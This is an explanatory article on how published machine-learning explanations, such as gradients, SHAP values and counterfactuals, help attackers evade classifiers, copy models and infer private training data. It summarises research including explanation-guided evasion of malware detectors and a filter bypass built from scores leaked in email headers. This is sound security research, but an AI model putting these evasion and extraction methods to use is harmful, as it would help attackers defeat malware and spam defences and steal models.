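# Explanations as an attack surface: what published interpretability outputs give away

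## Explanations, attackers and what counts as a leak

In machine learning, an explanation is any output beyond the prediction that shows why a model decided as it did. Companies attach explanations to automated decisions so that customers can contest the decisions, engineers can find faults and regulators can check compliance. The field that develops explanations, explainable AI (XAI), grew quickly after the US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme on it in the 2010s.

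Around 2018, security researchers began studying the same outputs as an attack surface, a place where an outsider can get something out of a system that its owner did not intend to give. They have used explanations to get malicious files past detectors, copy models and recover private records. How much an explanation reveals depends a good deal on its type.

### One refusal, three explanations

A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a simple formula. It adds 0.05 for every €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 0.4 for every payment missed in the past year and 0.05 for every €1,000 of existing debt, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant who does not know the formula has an income of €30,000, two missed payments and €12,000 of debt. The applicant scores 0.1, so the lender refuses the loan.

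The lender could answer with a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the decision. The average applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000, has missed 0.5 payments and scores 1.3. Compared with that average, this applicant's missed payments lowered the score by 0.6, the income by 0.5 and the debt by 0.1. The applicant now knows which facts counted and in what order, but not what the lender would do with a different application.

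Two common attribution methods are SHAP, which divides credit among the inputs by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around one input. Both give approximations, and they can disagree. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), ran both on 140 records of network traffic and measured a 25.5% disagreement rate between their top three features.

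An input gradient is a list of numbers that measure how much the model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Here the numbers are +0.05 per €1,000 of income, −0.4 per missed payment and −0.05 per €1,000 of debt. These are the lender's own weights, so one refusal letter reveals the whole formula except the cut-off. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from this case, in which the gradient of a linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ equals the weight vector w for every input x. A single gradient reveals less about a neural network, because the gradient can differ from one input to the next and each one gives only the local slope. For images, software usually displays the gradient as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

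A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For example, with one missed payment instead of two, this applicant would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. The explanation reveals a point just across the decision boundary, the line that separates refusals from approvals, even though it contains none of the model's weights. Someone mapping the boundary would otherwise have to find such points by trial and error.

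European law pushes firms towards answers of this last sort. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case of a mobile operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the firm that ran the check must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It added that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. So a lender in the EU can't deal with leakage by simply refusing to explain its decisions.

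Attributions, gradients and counterfactuals are usually local explanations, which means each explains one decision. Global explanations describe a model's behaviour as a whole. One example is a global surrogate, a small, readable model such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the large one. Influence functions connect a prediction to the training records that most affected it, which can show the reader other people's records.

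### Four things an attacker may want

The first published attacks on machine learning needed no explanations. The names for the attackers' goals come from that older work, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines most of these terms in its taxonomy of attacks.

Evasion means changing an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, misclassifies it. Attackers usually do this with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to flip the model's answer. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, say that adversarial examples are closely related to counterfactuals but differ in purpose, since people use counterfactuals to interpret a model and adversarial examples to deceive it. The same counterfactual in a lender's letter could lead one applicant to pay off a debt, as the lender intended, and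 another to hide the debt, which is evasion.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters (the numbers set during training), from what the model returns. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. The owner loses any commercial value that came from keeping the model secret. NIST also points out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker can study a good copy and use it to prepare them.

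The other two goals concern people's data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the model's training data. This can matter even when the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

Reconstruction, which many papers call model inversion, means recovering all or part of a private record. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, another such survey, count inferring a single hidden attribute, such as race or sex, as partial reconstruction. They also insist on asking whether the record belongs to someone in the training data or to someone who only asked for a decision. In the second case, it doesn't matter whether the model memorised anything. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks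 and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise list the data that users submit as a separate asset from the training data. Their example is a credit card application containing the applicant's salary, age and credit rating.

In all four cases the explanation is accurate enough to be useful, and the attacker is the person reading it. In a related literature, the reader is the victim. Baniecki and Biecek's survey is mostly about attacks in which someone alters the data or the model to change the explanation while keeping the prediction roughly the same, in order to mislead whoever relies on the explanation. One version is fairwashing, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as building a proxy that makes nearly the same predictions as an unfair model but gives an auditor fair-looking explanations. Nadeem and colleagues cover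 the two subjects in separate chapters, and the separation is worth keeping because a method for detecting manipulated explanations does not limit what an unmanipulated one reveals.

### What "black-box" leaves out

Security papers normally describe attackers by how much they know. In NIST's scheme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker can send queries but has little or no other knowledge of it, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. NIST defines query access as submitting queries and receiving predictions, meaning labels or confidence scores. This definition doesn't cover explanations returned with the predictions.

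The omission matters because a service can keep every parameter secret and still return gradients. The invented lender did this, and its applicant recovered the formula while still counting as a black-box attacker in the usual terminology. The larger the input, the more a gradient can reveal compared with a label. A yes-or-no answer about a picture of 28 by 28 pixels conveys at most one bit, whereas the input gradient for the same picture contains 784 numbers.

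Oksuz and colleagues found the black-box label on settings as different as a service that returns only a category, one that adds a counterfactual, and one that returns the full gradient. They propose recording six things about any attack:

𝒯 = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩

G is the attacker's goal, K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, and O is the form of the prediction. A_E is how the attacker obtains the explanation, and K_D is any other data and knowledge the attacker has. Q covers how many queries the attacker can make and whether later ones can depend on earlier answers. Two attacks are comparable only if the entries relevant to their goal match.

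A_E is the unfamiliar entry. Across the published attacks, Oksuz and colleagues find five ways of getting hold of an explanation:

- The service returns it. The attacker submits an input and receives the explanation with the decision. Such a service is an explanation interface, and its operator controls what comes back and how often.
- The attacker derives it from predictions. One way is to train a stand-in model on the target's answers and explain the stand-in. Switching off the explanation feature leaves this path open.
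- It leaks from someone else's report. A lender sends a customer a perfectly proper explanation, which the customer then shares online or a thief takes from storage. Limits on queries are of little use here, because the damaging document already exists.
- A privileged insider has it. Some quantities, such as the influence of each training record on the model, are normally available only to people with access to the model and its training.
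- The owner publishes it as a global artefact, for instance a surrogate decision tree that anyone can download. This is a fixed release: the owner chooses the contents once, and has no say over their use afterwards.

The person who sends the query, the person described in the record and the attacker can be different people, as with the leaked report, but papers tend to write about "the attacker" as though all three were the same person. Oksuz and colleagues ask authors to name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. In some reconstruction studies, the attacker practises on explanations of their own records and then uses what they learn on a stranger's report, so a rule limiting customers to explanations about themselves would not have protected the stranger.

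### Marginal leakage

Suppose an attack that uses explanations succeeds. It doesn't follow that the explanations were responsible, since many attacks do quite well on predictions alone. The comparison that matters is with the same attacker deprived of the explanation, and Oksuz and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success suited to the attack A. The attacker has the predictions o, background knowledge K and a query budget Q in both terms, but has the explanation e only in the first. The difference between the two terms is the marginal leakage, which is how much better the attacker does with the explanation than without it.

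In an invented example, a rival sends the lender 500 applications and trains a copy of the lender's model on the replies. When the replies contain only approvals and refusals, the copy agrees with the lender on 84% of new applications. When each refusal also carries a counterfactual, and nothing else changes, agreement rises to 91%, so the marginal leakage is 7 percentage points. If a paper compared the 91% with the 70% reached by an older attack that used a cruder learning method and no explanations, it would report a gain of 21 points. But 14 of those points come from the better learning method and would be gained without explanations.

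According to the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, many published studies resemble that imaginary paper. They add explanations together with a new optimiser, a new way of choosing queries or a different model architecture, and report the combined improvement. The survey's main example is a membership inference study by Liu and colleagues. To their credit, they also ran a version without explanations, which made the problem visible because that version also beat the older attacks by a good margin. The survey contrasts this with an extraction study by Yan and colleagues, which compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations within a single design.

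Even a careful comparison depends on the choice of M. For copying, M might be fidelity after a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries saved in reaching a fixed fidelity. For reconstruction, M is often an error, so leakage is the amount by which it falls. If the attacker's average error about a salary falls from €6,000 to €2,000, the leakage is €4,000. Averages can mislead in membership inference. An attack that classifies 1% of records with certainty and guesses the rest at random has an accuracy of 50.5%, which looks harmless even though the attack reliably reveals whether each record in that 1% was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want papers to report how many members an attack identifies when it misclassifies at most 1% of non-members.

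Query counts aren't a consistent measure either. A server can run the model many times to produce one SHAP or LIME explanation, so 100 queries with explanations may involve far more computation, and release far more information, than 100 queries without them.

If a model's parameters are already public, they belong to K, and the attacker could compute most explanations unaided. The marginal leakage from those explanations is close to zero, however revealing they look. But if the explainer also uses something else private, such as a set of reference records, the explanation can leak that.

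The raw success rate still matters, since a person whose medical record an attacker has recovered will not care which output revealed it. But an owner deciding whether to release explanations needs to know how much they add to that rate, and papers report this less often than their abstracts suggest.

### The 2026 corpus

In a 2026 survey, Oksuz and colleagues try to compare these attacks on the same terms. The survey covers 25 studies: 13 on extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstruction, with one counted under both of the first two. Each study had to evaluate one of these three attacks, the attack had to use an explanation, and the paper had to give enough detail for the reviewers to tell how the attacker got that explanation. They started with papers they had already gathered, added others from the reference lists of earlier surveys, and ran targeted checks for new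 work up to 2 August 2026.

The three reviewers acknowledge that this procedure is looser than a formal systematic review. Allana and colleagues used a more formal one, screening 1,943 studies from 2019 to 2024 and keeping 57. Their count includes work on defences and excludes preprints, so it isn't comparable with the 25 studies in the smaller corpus. The smaller corpus is more useful for comparing attacks because the three reviewers coded every study for the attacker's knowledge, data and queries. They decline to rank the attacks because a fidelity of 93% and a membership score of 0.93 measure different properties.

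The studies in the corpus mostly examine explanations of single decisions. Counterfactuals appear in eight of them, and SHAP-type values and raw gradients in six each. Nearly all the targets are models that classify tabular data or images, and there are few mature attacks on text or language-model interfaces.

Oksuz and colleagues cover only attacks on privacy and model confidentiality, so they exclude evasion with ordinary adversarial examples. Allana and colleagues leave out evasion for much the same reason. Nadeem and colleagues include it in a chapter on the offensive use of explanations, which also covers attackers who tamper with training data. Their 2022 review draws on 75 cybersecurity studies, most of which concern defenders who use explanations for their own work.

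## Explanations that help someone evade a classifier

The hypothetical lender's counterfactual, one missed payment instead of two, is an input close to the original that gets a different answer. Someone trying to fool an image classifier searches for much the same kind of input. Because of this similarity, some researchers regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same thing. If they are right, a firm that sends out counterfactuals is also giving recipients adversarial examples for its own model.

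### One calculation, two uses

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the calculation behind both searches as

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model and y the decision the searcher wants. The first term keeps the altered input close to the original, the second pulls the model's output towards y, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula is the same whatever the searcher's purpose.

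Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the results are. They compared a counterfactual method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their proofs treat the model as linear near the input, with a score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, which makes the decision boundary locally flat. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs straight towards it. With suitable settings all three methods take that route, and change the input by

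δ = w · (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

where s is the score at the boundary and w is the input gradient.

The lender's model is linear everywhere, so the formula applies to it exactly. The applicant scored 0.1 and needed 0.5. With income and debt measured in thousands of euros, δ is €121 more income, €121 less debt and 0.97 fewer missed payments. Software for explaining the refusal and software for attacking the model would return the same three numbers. Missed payments are whole numbers, so a sensible lender would round 0.97 to one in the letter and leave out the changes to income and debt, which gives the counterfactual the applicant already had.

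With other settings the results drift apart. Let μ be the weight that the counterfactual method gives to staying close to the original. If the boundary lies at a score of zero, the formulas in Pawelczyk and colleagues put the counterfactual and the DeepFool example at a distance of

μ · |f(x)| / (‖w‖ · (μ + ‖w‖²))

from each other. The distance shrinks to nothing as μ does, and also as the applicant's score approaches the boundary, so the people whose counterfactuals look most like attacks are those who only just missed approval. For the general case the paper proves upper bounds on the distance, which depend on the same quantities.

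The bounds held for every pair of points in tests on three real datasets, covering income, bail decisions and German credit applications. On the income and bail data, the researchers also checked whether the attacks and explanations changed the same features most. Some methods follow the gradient, while others search only among inputs that resemble real data. The average rank correlation between attack and explanation was 0.90 to 1.00 when both used the same type of method, where 1 means an identical order, but fell as low as 0.63 when the types differed.

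To compare counterfactual methods and attacks on equal terms, Pawelczyk and colleagues let both change every feature, including age and gender. Practical counterfactual methods usually hold such features fixed, because a customer can't act on advice to change them. The letters lenders send to customers therefore probably resemble attacks somewhat less than the correlations suggest.

### Meaning or truth

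Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought it differed from a good explanation in two ways. Attacks on images usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes few features, and the altered images don't correspond to anything that could occur in the world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be but still explains nothing. Adversarial images also keep working after they are printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can occur in the world.

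Browne and Swift accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what the features mean to a person. A loan applicant can understand that their income was €5,000 too low, but being told that a pixel was slightly too red wouldn't help anyone make sense of a decision. This would explain why searching for a small change that flips a model's decision produces useful explanations in lending and baffling pictures in image recognition.

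Freiesleben doesn't think meaning can be the dividing line, because people have built attacks on models of tabular data out of perfectly meaningful features. In an example of his own, a woman gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He draws the line at truth instead:

- A counterfactual to x is an input x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial example to x is any input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), for which f(x′) also differs from the true label of x′.

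The true label is the one a competent human judge would give, and ε is a limit on distance. He argues for the extra condition by imagining a classifier that labels every input correctly. It would still have counterfactuals, since any handwritten 3 has some nearest 9, but it would have no adversarial examples, so the two must differ.

The definitions also differ, less importantly, in how close the new input must be to the original. A counterfactual has to be the nearest input that gets a different decision, because a more distant one can include changes that didn't affect the decision. If the letter to a woman refused a loan described a successful applicant who earned more and was also a man, she might conclude that her gender cost her the loan when it had no effect. Attackers can accept some extra distance and may even want it, since examples further across the decision boundary tend to fool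 other models too.

Freiesleben can also explain the pattern Browne and Swift noticed. An image has so many pixels that the training examples cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A search for the nearest input that gets a different answer will therefore probably end at one unlike anything in the training data, where the model makes mistakes. Loan records have fewer features, with simpler relations between them, so such mistakes are less likely.

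### Paying off a debt and hiding one

Suppose the lender's letter gives a different counterfactual, that the applicant would have scored 0.5 and got the loan with €4,000 of debt instead of €12,000. If two people in exactly this position apply again, one after paying off €8,000 and the other after moving €8,000 of debt to an account the lender can't see, their new applications will be identical.

The equations are the same for both applicants, since both made the same change to the same input. Both also understood the letter, and the second applicant knew what to hide because the letter was clear.

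Comparing the classification with the true label is a better test, but only if the true label belongs to the applicant. Freiesleben's definition attaches it to the input, and the two applicants' inputs are identical, so the definition doesn't separate them. However, he also distinguishes a model from the process in which someone uses it, and the second applicant cheats in that process by misreporting the household's finances on the form.

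Even then, an applicant's honesty doesn't determine whether the lender's decision is correct. If the first applicant emptied a savings account to clear the debt, and the lender never asks about savings, the new loan may be as risky as the old one would have been. Approving it would then be a mistake, even though the applicant was honest. The second applicant lied but may repay every instalment, which would make the approval correct. Browne and Swift note a further difficulty with such decisions, that "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". A lender that refuses someone never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

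Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from someone acting on an explanation. For these two applicants, at least, the lender can't tell by examining the application more closely. It would have to check the debts against another record, or base its advice on facts that are hard to fake. A better method of computing counterfactuals would help the honest and dishonest applicants about equally.

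### Attackers who explain their own model

The true label is much clearer for malware. A malicious program that a detector classifies as harmless is still malicious, and its author does not want to make it benign.

*Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help attackers evade a malware classifier. The researchers, who worked at the security company Deep Instinct, targeted a classifier that judged Windows programs by 2,381 features and classified 97.57% of the test files correctly. The simulated attackers could see its verdicts but not its workings, so they trained their own neural network on similar data. They ran explanation methods on that network to rank the features that made each malicious file look malicious. Then they altered features in that order, changing only those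 they could without breaking the program, until the target accepted the file.

This works only if the two models rely on similar features, which they did. When the models shared training files and features, SHAP's feature rankings for the two scored 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top-ranked features. The score was still 0.934 when the training files differed and the features only partly overlapped. Random rankings scored between 0.018 and 0.123.

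The researchers then compared attacks that followed SHAP's ranking with attacks that followed a random one. The percentages below show how many of the malicious files the target originally detected got past it after alteration, with the average number of altered features in brackets.

| What the attackers' model shared with the target | SHAP ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same training files and same features | 37.66% (3.47) | 36.36% (4.10) |
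| Same features, different training files | 35.06% (3.79) | 11.54% (3.63) |
| Different training files, partly different features | 34.42% (3.87) | 0.11% (7.91) |

The two models had different architectures in every row. In the bottom row, each model used a random half of the features, and they shared 32% of the full set. Three other explanation methods came within a percentage point of SHAP in every row.

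The explanations thus added about 1 percentage point for the best-informed attackers and 34 for the worst-informed. The second figure needs some caution because the random ranking's success fell from 36% to 12% when only the training files changed, even though making a random ranking takes no training data. Luck or some other part of the attack may have contributed to the fall, and the paper gives only one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated random draws. A random order is also a weak baseline, since an attacker without explanations would surely think of something better.

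For anyone deciding what to publish, the more important fact is that the attackers explained their own model. The target's owner had released no explanations, so withholding them would not have lowered any figure in the table. Explanations of the target might not have helped much either, because the two models' rankings agreed so closely. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people who call for more interpretable classifiers should weigh the added vulnerability, but their experiment shows only that explanation software is useful to attackers. They didn't test whether a detector becomes easier to evade when its vendor explains its verdicts.

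### Stronger attackers without explanations

In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) disguised malicious Android apps by changing 75 features, and compared two ways of choosing them. One used SHAP. The other used simple counts of which features are common in harmless apps and rare in malicious ones, or the reverse.

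The attackers had full knowledge of one detector, which caught 96.87% of the original apps, 76.88% of those altered using counts and 14.36% of those altered using SHAP. The researchers then used VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many scanners, to test the apps on 60 antivirus engines that the attackers knew nothing about. On average, 56.15% of the engines flagged an original app, 45.58% flagged an app altered using counts and 38.85% flagged one altered using SHAP.

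The paper's summary of its contributions gives a more dramatic figure, an average of 36.69 engines bypassed out of 60, which includes the 26.31 that missed the malware before it was altered. The alterations account for the other 10.4, of which simple counts achieve 6.3 by themselves and SHAP adds about four. Computing the SHAP values took around six hours, compared with ten seconds for the counts.

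So explanations added 63 percentage points against a detector the attackers already had in full, and 7 against detectors they didn't know. Rosenberg and colleagues found the opposite, that explanations helped most when attackers knew least. Much of the difference probably comes from what the explanations were compared with. Random choice works much less well when the attacker knows little, whereas counts from public data carry over to other detectors quite well. For unfamiliar commercial engines, whose makers had published no explanations, the 7 points seem a better guide to what explanations add than the 34.

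Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, used explanations to examine attacks rather than to carry them out. They attacked seven malware detectors and one model that read handwritten digits, then ran LIME or SHAP on the altered inputs to see which alterations had pushed the model towards its mistake. On average, 36% of the alterations had pushed it towards the correct answer instead. In 45% of the altered samples, the changes were only weakly connected to the mistake. An attack can apparently have a high success rate even when many of its alterations are useless or counterproductive.

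They then reran the attacks, using explanations to choose which features to alter. The models' accuracy fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. Because the rest of the attack stayed the same, this drop roughly measures marginal leakage. The benefit varied widely. Of the two models that worked on the same public malware data that Rosenberg and colleagues used, one lost a further 28.9 points and the other lost 0.4, though the unguided attack had already reduced the second model's accuracy to 12%.

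Amich and Eshete altered feature values without building working programs from them, so their figures don't show how many real files would have evaded the classifier. Faults in the explanation methods also carry over into the diagnosis. After the guided attack on one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), LIME still classed 51% of the alterations as counterproductive, although the attack had reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Amich and Eshete suspect that LIME's linear approximation is poorly suited to such a model.

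Here the explained model was the target itself, as it was when Sun and colleagues attacked the detector they knew in full. The attackers still made the explanations themselves, because LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs for many slightly different inputs. The vendor would not have stopped them by withholding explanations, but might have by limiting queries. Offering LIME explanations as a service would have saved the attackers some work and queries, though none of the three studies measures how much that would have helped.

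Explanations may also help with poisoning, which the review by Nadeem and colleagues covers alongside evasion. The attacker adds altered records to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies certain inputs, and a feature ranking indicates which features the model is likely to rely on. The attacker also needs a way to add those records, which no explanation provides.

### Scores in an email header

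In one well-documented case, the information that helped researchers evade a classifier did come from its vendor. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Proofpoint's email filter, Email Protection, left its model's output scores in email headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. Researchers used the scores to train a copy of the model. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, what they learned from the copy let them write emails that got past the live system. They presented the work at a security conference in 2019, and NIST added the flaw to the US vulnerability database in March 2020 (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020).

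In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that every version of the product was affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It explained that the score in question was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from old scores would not match it. These objections don't refute the researchers' result, but they reduce what a spammer could have gained from it.

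Proofpoint told customers how to keep the header from reaching outsiders and said they could turn it off entirely without making the filter less effective. Customers had mainly used it to see how messages scored. A score is a more detailed prediction and gives no reasons, so this was a leak of diagnostic output and only loosely a leak of explanations. But the header served the same purpose as many explanations, which is to let legitimate users see what the system is doing, and withholding it would have closed the route the researchers took.

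MITRE ATLAS also describes an attack on an antimalware product from Kaspersky. Part of the product ran on the user's computer, where it extracted features from each file and sent them to a model in the cloud. Researchers reverse-engineered that part and learned which features the model received. They also trained their own model on the product's verdicts, and most of the malicious files they then disguised got past the detector. Kaspersky had published no explanation of its model, but the software on its customers' computers revealed which features the model used. A vendor would give away roughly the same information by publishing a global explanation.

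## Copying a model from its gradients and counterfactuals

The researchers who got past Proofpoint's email filter first used its scores to train a copy of it. Copying a model from its outputs alone usually takes many queries. It may take far fewer if the service also returns explanations, and a simple enough model takes only one.

The model f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ has the gradient (2, −3, 0.5) at every input, so a single gradient reveals all of its weights. Someone who saw only outputs would need three of them, from linearly independent inputs, to solve for the weights. If the model had 1,000 features, they would need 1,000 outputs, but one gradient would still be enough.

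Many scoring models pass the result through an S-shaped function that turns it into a probability, but the weights are still easy to recover from a gradient. Milli and colleagues note that the gradient is then the weight vector multiplied by f(x) · (1 − f(x)), so anyone who knows the probability f(x) can divide that number out. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, working out the weights takes one gradient and one probability, instead of 784 probabilities.

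### How gradients reveal hidden units

One gradient isn't enough to copy a neural network. Milli and colleagues worked out how many are enough for a network with a single hidden layer, which has the form

f(x) = w₁ · max(⟨A₁, x⟩, 0) + … + w_h · max(⟨A_h, x⟩, 0)

The network has d inputs and h hidden units. Unit i computes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights Aᵢ and replaces a negative sum with zero, a rule known as ReLU. The network multiplies unit i's result by wᵢ and adds up the products. Papers usually call this a two-layer ReLU network because it has two sets of weights.

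The theorem assumes that

- each weight vector Aᵢ has length 1,
- no two of these vectors lie along the same line, and
- the vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can recover a function identical to f with probability 1 − δ using O(h log(h/δ)) queries (at most a constant times h log(h/δ)), each returning both the output and the gradient. Without gradients, the attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries. Oksuz and colleagues call these output-only queries "label queries", although each returns an exact number, which reveals more than a category would.

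Only linear independence restricts which networks the theorem covers, since anyone can rewrite a network of this form to meet the other two conditions. It rules out every network with more hidden units than inputs, because at most d vectors in d-dimensional space can be linearly independent. The theorem also assumes that the service returns exact gradients for any input the attacker chooses. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

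A small network shows why gradients are informative. Suppose f(x) = 3 · max(x₁, 0) + 2 · max(x₂, 0). The gradient is (3, 2) where both inputs are positive. It is (3, 0) where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, because the second unit is off. The difference between the two gradients, (0, 2), is the second unit's contribution to the gradient.

The same holds for any network of this form. While the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model whose gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over those units. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by that unit's wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. The output is continuous there, so a single output doesn't reveal whether the input is near a point where a unit switches.

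Counting parameters shows that the theorem's figure is close to the lowest possible. A network with d = 784 inputs and h = 100 hidden units has dh + h = 78,500 parameters. Each gradient supplies 784 numbers, so an attacker needs about 100 gradients to get as many numbers as there are parameters. If each query returned only one number, the attacker would need at least 78,500 queries. The theorem allows somewhat more than 100 gradients because its bound includes a logarithm and an unstated constant.

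An attacker who sees only precise numerical outputs can still estimate a gradient by measuring how the output responds to a small change in each input. This takes about d queries per gradient, and Milli and colleagues proved that a version of their method works this way. The gradients here therefore reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't learn from outputs, but they reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model by a factor of roughly d.

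### Savings on image classifiers

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of networks that the theorem doesn't cover. They used two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. They trained three networks on each collection, then trained one copy of each network to match its outputs and another to match both its outputs and its gradients. The attackers had real images of the right kind but no correct labels.

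On the digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a common design for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. The savings in the main experiments were roughly as follows.

| Network copied | Images | Reduction in queries with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Digits | 1,000-fold |
| Two layers | Digits | 100-fold |
| Convolutional | Digits | 100-fold |
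| Convolutional | Photographs | 100-fold |
| VGG11 | Photographs | 10-fold |
| ResNet-18 | Photographs | 10-fold |

VGG11 and ResNet-18 are larger networks designed for photographs. The saving for the convolutional network was about the same on photographs as on digits, so it seems to depend more on the network than on the images. This is probably because the number of values in a gradient depends only on the size of the image, while a larger network has many more parameters to recover. If so, the saving should shrink further for larger models, but the experiments stop at ResNet-18.

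Ten queries is well below the counting argument's minimum of 100 because the theorem is about recovering an identical function, and the experiment had an easier goal. A copy can classify 95% of digits correctly without having the original's parameters, which would be good enough for many attackers.

In these tests the copy had the same design as the original, but a real attacker might not know the original's design. When Milli and colleagues used different designs, gradients helped most if the copy was more complex than the original. Gradients still cut the queries 100-fold when a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, but when a one-layer network copied a two-layer network, they cut them only 10-fold, at least at first. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

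The researchers also tried querying with random noise instead of real images. The copy of the digit network reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries without them. On photographs, the same design reached 50% after 10 gradient queries and 11% after 10,000 ordinary ones, barely better than guessing among ten categories. Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no suitable data, although 50% accuracy limits the usefulness of the photograph copy.

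### Millions of queries without any data

Attackers who have no images can do better than noise by using data-free extraction, in which a second network, the generator, produces inputs that are useful for training the copy. Training the generator requires information about how the original model's output would respond to changes in those inputs, which is what an input gradient contains. Attackers who see only predictions need many queries to estimate this gradient. If the service explains its predictions with gradients, they can get it directly from the explanations.

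In *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) studied how to copy a model using its gradients. Oksuz and colleagues cite results from the 2024 version of the work. Without explanations, the method needed 20 million queries to produce a CIFAR-10 copy with 81.13% accuracy. With gradients, it reached that accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61% after 20 million.

Because the two attacks used closely matched networks and training, this is a fairly good measurement of how much the explanations add to the leakage. They saved 17.5 million queries at a fixed accuracy, or added 10.5 percentage points of accuracy at a fixed number of queries. Even so, at one query a second, 2.5 million queries would take about a month and 20 million nearly eight months. Oksuz and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that anyone can easily exploit every service that returns gradients.

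### When cleaned-up gradients stop helping

Raw gradients make noisy pictures, so explanation software usually processes them before displaying them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered versions of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Results are mixed on whether such processing makes a model harder to copy.

Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, even with settings chosen to produce the clearest saliency maps. But Miura and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients in a data-free attack and found that images that were harder to classify required more accurate gradients. According to Oksuz and colleagues' summary, both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped copy models trained on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but worked less well on CIFAR-10.

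The attacks use gradients for different purposes, which may explain the disagreement. Milli and colleagues' attackers already had suitable images and used the gradients as extra training targets for the copy. In MEGEX, the gradients also determine which images the generator produces, so a distorted gradient may lead to poor training data as well as a poor target. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

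Explanations can help a copy more on hard data than on easy data. Oksuz and colleagues report that in Yan and colleagues' single-design comparison, feature attributions improved the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on clothing pictures, but by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which are harder. Presumably the predictions alone already gave a good copy on the easy images, leaving less for the explanations to add.

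The survey also describes a study of networks that classify graphs, such as molecular structures. On one chemical dataset, using explanations increased the copy's fidelity by 11.59 percentage points over an attack that used only predictions. The gains varied with the network and the explanation method.

### A point just across the boundary

Gradients are of little use to someone who wants to know why a lender turned them down, which is one reason firms prefer counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactual explanations let people understand a decision without revealing the model's internal logic. Each explanation covers only what would have changed one person's outcome.

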